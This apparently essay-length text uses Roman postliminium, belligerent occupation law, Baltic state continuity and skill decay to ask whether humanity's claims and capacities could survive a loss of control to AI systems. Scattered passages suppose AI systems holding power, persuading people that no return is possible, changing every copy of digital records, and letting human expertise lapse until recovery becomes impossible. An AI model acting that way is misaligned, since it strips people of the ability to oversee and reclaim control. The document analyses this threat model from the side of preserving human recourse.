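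Whatever a son acquired under his father's authority generally belonged to the father. Suppose the enemy captures a father in year 1, and his son buys a field in year 3. If the father returns in year 10, the field has been the father's since year 3. If he dies in captivity in year 10, the son has been independent since year 1, and the field has been the son's since he bought it. In year 5 nobody can yet say who owns the field, and the jurists accepted that the son's position was uncertain.

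The fiction had limits. A Roman could become the owner of land by holding it continuously for long enough, but captivity interrupted that period if he had been holding the land himself, because no law could undo what had happened. Captivity also ended his marriage, even if his wife stayed in his house and wanted the marriage to continue. The couple could remarry if both agreed. While he was captive, his son could marry without his consent, since the son could not be expected to wait for his return.

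Ownership and offices are largely claims, which people can keep even while they are unable to exercise them. Work and marriage consist mostly of what people do from day to day, which they can't postpone in the same way. If a plumber lost her firm to machines for twenty years, she might get the firm back, but she would still have missed twenty years of plumbing.

Rome also refused postliminium to deserters and to soldiers who had surrendered. If people gradually gave up control to AI systems for convenience, a Roman lawyer might have said that postliminium didn't apply because nobody had captured them. But the rule seems to have been meant to discourage surrender, and it is a poor guide to what people deserve if they handed over more control than they realised.

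### Occupied countries

The Dutch jurist Hugo de Groot, in *De iure belli ac pacis* (1625), asked when a whole people could have postliminium, the right to regain its former legal status after enemy capture. He thought that a people freed by its allies would recover its liberty, but that a population broken up by the enemy might no longer be the same people.

Modern law deals with a temporary loss of control mainly through the rules on occupation, under which an occupier has effective authority but doesn't become the sovereign. Under Article 42 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, territory is occupied when a hostile army actually has authority over it. Under Article 43, power has passed in fact to the occupier, which must restore public order while respecting the existing laws unless this is absolutely impossible. The occupier can't make people swear allegiance. It may manage the state's forests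 and use what they yield, but it can't sell the forests themselves.

Dinstein's *The International Law of Belligerent Occupation* quotes an American military manual that calls the absent government of an occupied country a "temporarily ousted sovereign authority". That government can keep its sovereignty in exile even if the enemy has overrun the whole country, as long as its own forces or its allies go on fighting. The occupier has the same duties whether its invasion was lawful or criminal.

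All this assumes that the old government might come back. The American tribunal that tried Nazi judges and legal officials at Nuremberg quoted the lawyer John Fried, who wrote in 1946 that the Hague rules were meant for "a phase of an as yet undecided war". Germany had surrendered unconditionally in May 1945, and in June the four Allies took over all its government's powers. Fried concluded that the limits on an occupier no longer applied to them in the same way.

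The doctrine behind this is debellatio, which holds that complete defeat can extinguish a state and end the occupation with it. Dinstein accepts the doctrine but warns against declaring a state dead too soon. The international tribunal at Nuremberg said the doctrine had never applied "so long as there was an army in the field" trying to free the occupied countries.

Debellatio, the doctrine that a state ceases to exist when it is completely defeated, has an ugly consequence, since a conqueror can escape an occupier's duties by winning more thoroughly. Some lawyers thought the German state had ended in 1945, but West Germany's Constitutional Court held in 1973 that it had survived the collapse, so Germany isn't a clear example of debellatio.

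### Fifty-one years in the Baltic

In June 1940 the Soviet Union occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. It staged elections with a single list of candidates, and the resulting assemblies asked to join the Soviet Union, which annexed all three countries that summer. On 23 July the acting US Secretary of State, Sumner Welles, announced that the United States would not recognise the annexation. According to the University of Maryland's *United States Non-Recognition Policy*, that remained the official American position until the three countries declared independence in 1990 and 1991. Britain had a similar policy, but Sweden and Nazi Germany recognised the annexation.

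The new puppet ministers ordered Baltic diplomats to hand their buildings to Soviet officials and come home. Many refused. Before the invasion, Latvia's government had arranged for its envoy in London, Kārlis Zariņš, to take charge of its missions abroad. Western governments had frozen the Baltic states' bank accounts, and the interest helped keep the missions open. For fifty years the missions issued passports that most Western countries accepted, though they had no power in Riga or Tallinn.

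In a book published in English in 1966, the French political thinker Raymond Aron wrote that "the Baltic States have ceased to exist". Mälksoo (2022), an Estonian legal scholar, quotes the passage in a study of how they came back. By the end of 1991 all three were independent, and they maintained that they were the same states as before. Latvia revived its 1922 constitution and numbers its parliaments from the one elected that year. In *Doctrine of State Continuity. Latvia's Experience*, Ziemele, Lerhis and colleagues (2021) state the full doctrine that Latvia existed in law throughout the occupation. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Baltic states are not successor states of the former Soviet Union* reports that the three states' ambassadors wrote to complain about a series of articles on the Soviet legacy, objecting that their countries had restored their independence and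 were not products of the Soviet collapse.

Mälksoo compares the official story to Snow White's sleep, and cites several scholars who consider it a legal fiction or a political decision. But property and citizenship rights depended on it. Farmland went back to its 1940 owners or their heirs. Estonia and Latvia gave automatic citizenship only to people who had been citizens in 1940 and their descendants, so hundreds of thousands of residents with roots elsewhere in the Soviet Union had to apply. Reviving suspended rights can be hard on people who built their lives during the suspension, many of whom had no part in the original wrong.

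### Who would keep humanity's claim?

The Baltic claim survived because foreign governments upheld it, records of the old states existed, many people remembered those states, and a few could still speak in their name. Some of these conditions would be missing if every human had lost control.

The clearest difference is that a loss affecting all of humanity would leave no human government outside it, whereas American banks and ministries were beyond Soviet reach. Some AI systems might uphold people's claims against other AI systems, though they would need a reason to. Recognition by foreign governments also had limits. It kept the Baltic countries' claim ready but did not bring the Soviet Union down. The chance to act on the claim came mostly from the Soviet Union's own reforms and breakdown, together with mass movements in the Baltic countries.

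Records can survive without foreign allies. Lithuanian partisans, who fought Soviet rule from the forests until the 1950s, kept records of promotions, medals and payments for food, and many stayed hidden from the secret police until independence. People could bury title deeds and constitutions in the same way. Digital records would be less safe, since the systems that stored them could change every copy.

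Living memory of a lost order lasts only so long. Robert Kann, a historian of restorations, wrote in 1968 that an old order had a reasonable chance of returning only within 35 to 40 years of its fall. Norkus, Markevičiūtė and colleagues (2023), in *Demographic Continuity as a Necessary Condition of Performable Post-communist Token Social Restorations*, argue that Kann should have counted survivors instead of years. In 1990, half a century after the Soviet takeover, 29 per cent of Estonia's population, 30 per cent of Latvia's and 28 per cent of Lithuania's had been born before it.

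Norkus and colleagues distinguish restoring the same thing from making another of its kind. If someone rubs the legs off a letter A on a blackboard, one can redraw them, but if the whole letter has gone, one can only write a new A. They propose that a society can be restored in the first sense only if enough of its members are left:

| Share of the population | Proposed minimum | Latvia in 1990 (counting from 1940) | Georgia in 1991 (counting from 1921) |
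|---|---|---|---|
| Alive before the break | 20% | 29.9% | 6.1% |
| At least 10 years old at the break | 10% | 17.3% | 1.8% |
| At least 15 years old at the break | 7% | 11.7% | 0.7% |

Georgia also claims continuity with the republic it lost in 1921, but it did not return property to the old owners. Restitution is easier when there are survivors, because they can say who owned what and fewer heirs are quarrelling over it.

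The exact minimums are not very reliable. Norkus and colleagues took them from Latvia's own figures, counted from the end of its democracy in 1934 and rounded down, so Latvia was almost certain to meet them. Countries with few survivors had also spent longer under communism, so the two explanations are hard to separate. And Albania falls below all three minimums, although in 1993 it passed a law promising former owners restitution or compensation. Still, within about a century of a full loss of control, nobody alive would remember human government at first hand, unless AI systems greatly lengthened people's lives.

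It can be harder to find someone to resume an office than someone who remembers it. Estonia struggled to revive its 1937 constitution because the upper chamber of parliament helped nominate the president, and the president appointed some of the upper chamber. By 1991 the old president and almost all the chamber's members were dead. Heinrich Mark, the acting president in exile, might have filled the seats, but the assembly drafting a new constitution never considered asking him. In October 1992 he handed his credentials to the newly elected president. Estonia could do without the old procedure because its voters could adopt another.

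### Was it over in 1966?

An Estonian woman in 1966 might have kept the deed to a farm her parents owned before the Soviet annexation. Whether the farm was in some sense still hers seems to depend on whether Soviet rule would end, which nobody could know at the time. The same difficulty would arise for every concept that people hoped to use again after losing control. Whether a loss is permanent is a fact about the future, so it is odd that it should affect what "owner" or "government" means today.

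One answer is that the meaning depends on what people can reasonably expect. This is roughly how Fried understood the Hague rules, which protect an absent sovereign as long as the war is undecided. An advantage is that people can apply this test while the loss is still going on. The woman's deed is a claim worth keeping if she has a fair chance of getting the farm back, but it has only sentimental value if she has none.

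But reasonable people can be wrong. The evidence most observers had in 1966 suggested that the deed was only a souvenir, yet twenty-five years later it could have got her family the land. If meaning depended on expectation, her ownership would have lapsed as hope faded and revived under Mikhail Gorbachev, even though nothing on the farm had changed. Expectations can also be manipulated. If AI systems persuaded people that no return was possible, the persuasion itself would help to void their claims under this test.

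The alternative is that only later events settle the matter, as they settled who owned the Roman son's field. The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out in 1965 that the Thirty Years War began in 1618, although nobody at the time could have known to describe it that way. Historians can likewise describe 1940 as the start of an interruption because they know what happened in 1991.

This fits the way people talk about the past, but it can be unfair to those who had to act before the outcome was known. In 1965 Marijonas Misiukonis, a junior officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, took part in an operation to capture Antanas Kraujelis, one of the last Lithuanian partisans. In 1999 Lithuania's parliament declared that the partisans' council had been the only legal authority in the occupied country. Misiukonis, who had served as interior minister of independent Lithuania, was prosecuted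 from 2009. The Supreme Court acquitted him in 2016, after the defence argued that he could not have known that Kraujelis was a partisan and had taken him for a dangerous bandit. Although later events had changed Kraujelis's legal standing, the court judged Misiukonis by what he could have known in 1965.

Another drawback of waiting for later events is that continued absence never proves the loss permanent, though a return would show at once that it was temporary. A Roman captive's case closed when he died, but a people's case would stay open unless the people died out.

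A full loss of control is permanent if there is no realistic way back. That is largely a fact about the present, whereas both answers treat permanence as a matter of what will happen. A prisoner whose cell door is unlocked has a way out, even if he never tries the handle and dies inside. On this view, Aron may have misjudged the situation in 1966 itself, when the Soviet Union was already weaker than it looked and the American policy was still in force.

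This doesn't remove all the uncertainty, because "realistic" is a matter of degree and the people inside may have no way to test the door. But it gives each answer a role, since people must act on their expectations in the meantime and later events show whether those expectations were right. The woman's deed had a use in 1966 if there was a real chance that a court would one day honour it, whatever she or Aron believed. It would have lost that use when that chance disappeared, and she might not have noticed.

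### How a way back closes

A way back can disappear without anyone closing it, because people forget how to do what they no longer practise. Suppose AI systems take over a country's power grid, and the 10,000 engineers who could run it are spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65. Nobody trains any more of them, so 250 retire each year. Taking the grid back would need more than 2,000, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance of an opportunity to do so, perhaps because the systems break down:

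| Years since the takeover | Engineers left | Chance of an opportunity while enough remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 48% |
| 10 | 7,500 | 36% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 22% |
| 30 | 2,500 | 4% |
| 32 | 2,000 | 0% |

The loss becomes permanent after 32 years, when one more engineer retires. If people trained enough replacements to last a century, the chance at the start would be 87 per cent. Real skills don't vanish when the number of people who have them falls to a fixed level, and a few good teachers could rebuild a profession if they had time. But an opportunity might be short, and a country without electricity can't wait four years for new engineers to finish their degrees.

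Records are a weaker safeguard than they seem. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process and most of the experts had left. Engineers eventually rebuilt the process, but the product was faulty. According to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the original had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which the new plant's cleaning process removed. The people who first made Fogbank hadn't known the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down.

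Skills may also weaken while people are still practising. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one growth in 28 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22 per cent of those they examined without it afterwards. The study compared different patients in the two periods, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

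Decay isn't inevitable, however. Carpenters in Japan rebuild the wooden shrines at Ise about every twenty years, but civil wars stopped the full rebuilding for more than 120 years, until the late sixteenth century. When it resumed, no carpenter who had worked on the previous shrines was still alive. The craft survived partly because people still needed other wooden buildings, so carpenters kept training apprentices.

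People under AI rule would keep some skills in the same way. Those who ran village councils would still know how to chair a meeting, draft a rule and count votes. Village life would not teach them to run a national power grid or command an army, and simulators would help only if the AI systems allowed them and the simulations stayed accurate. After AI systems had spent thirty years redesigning the grid, even engineers who remembered everything might not know how to run it.
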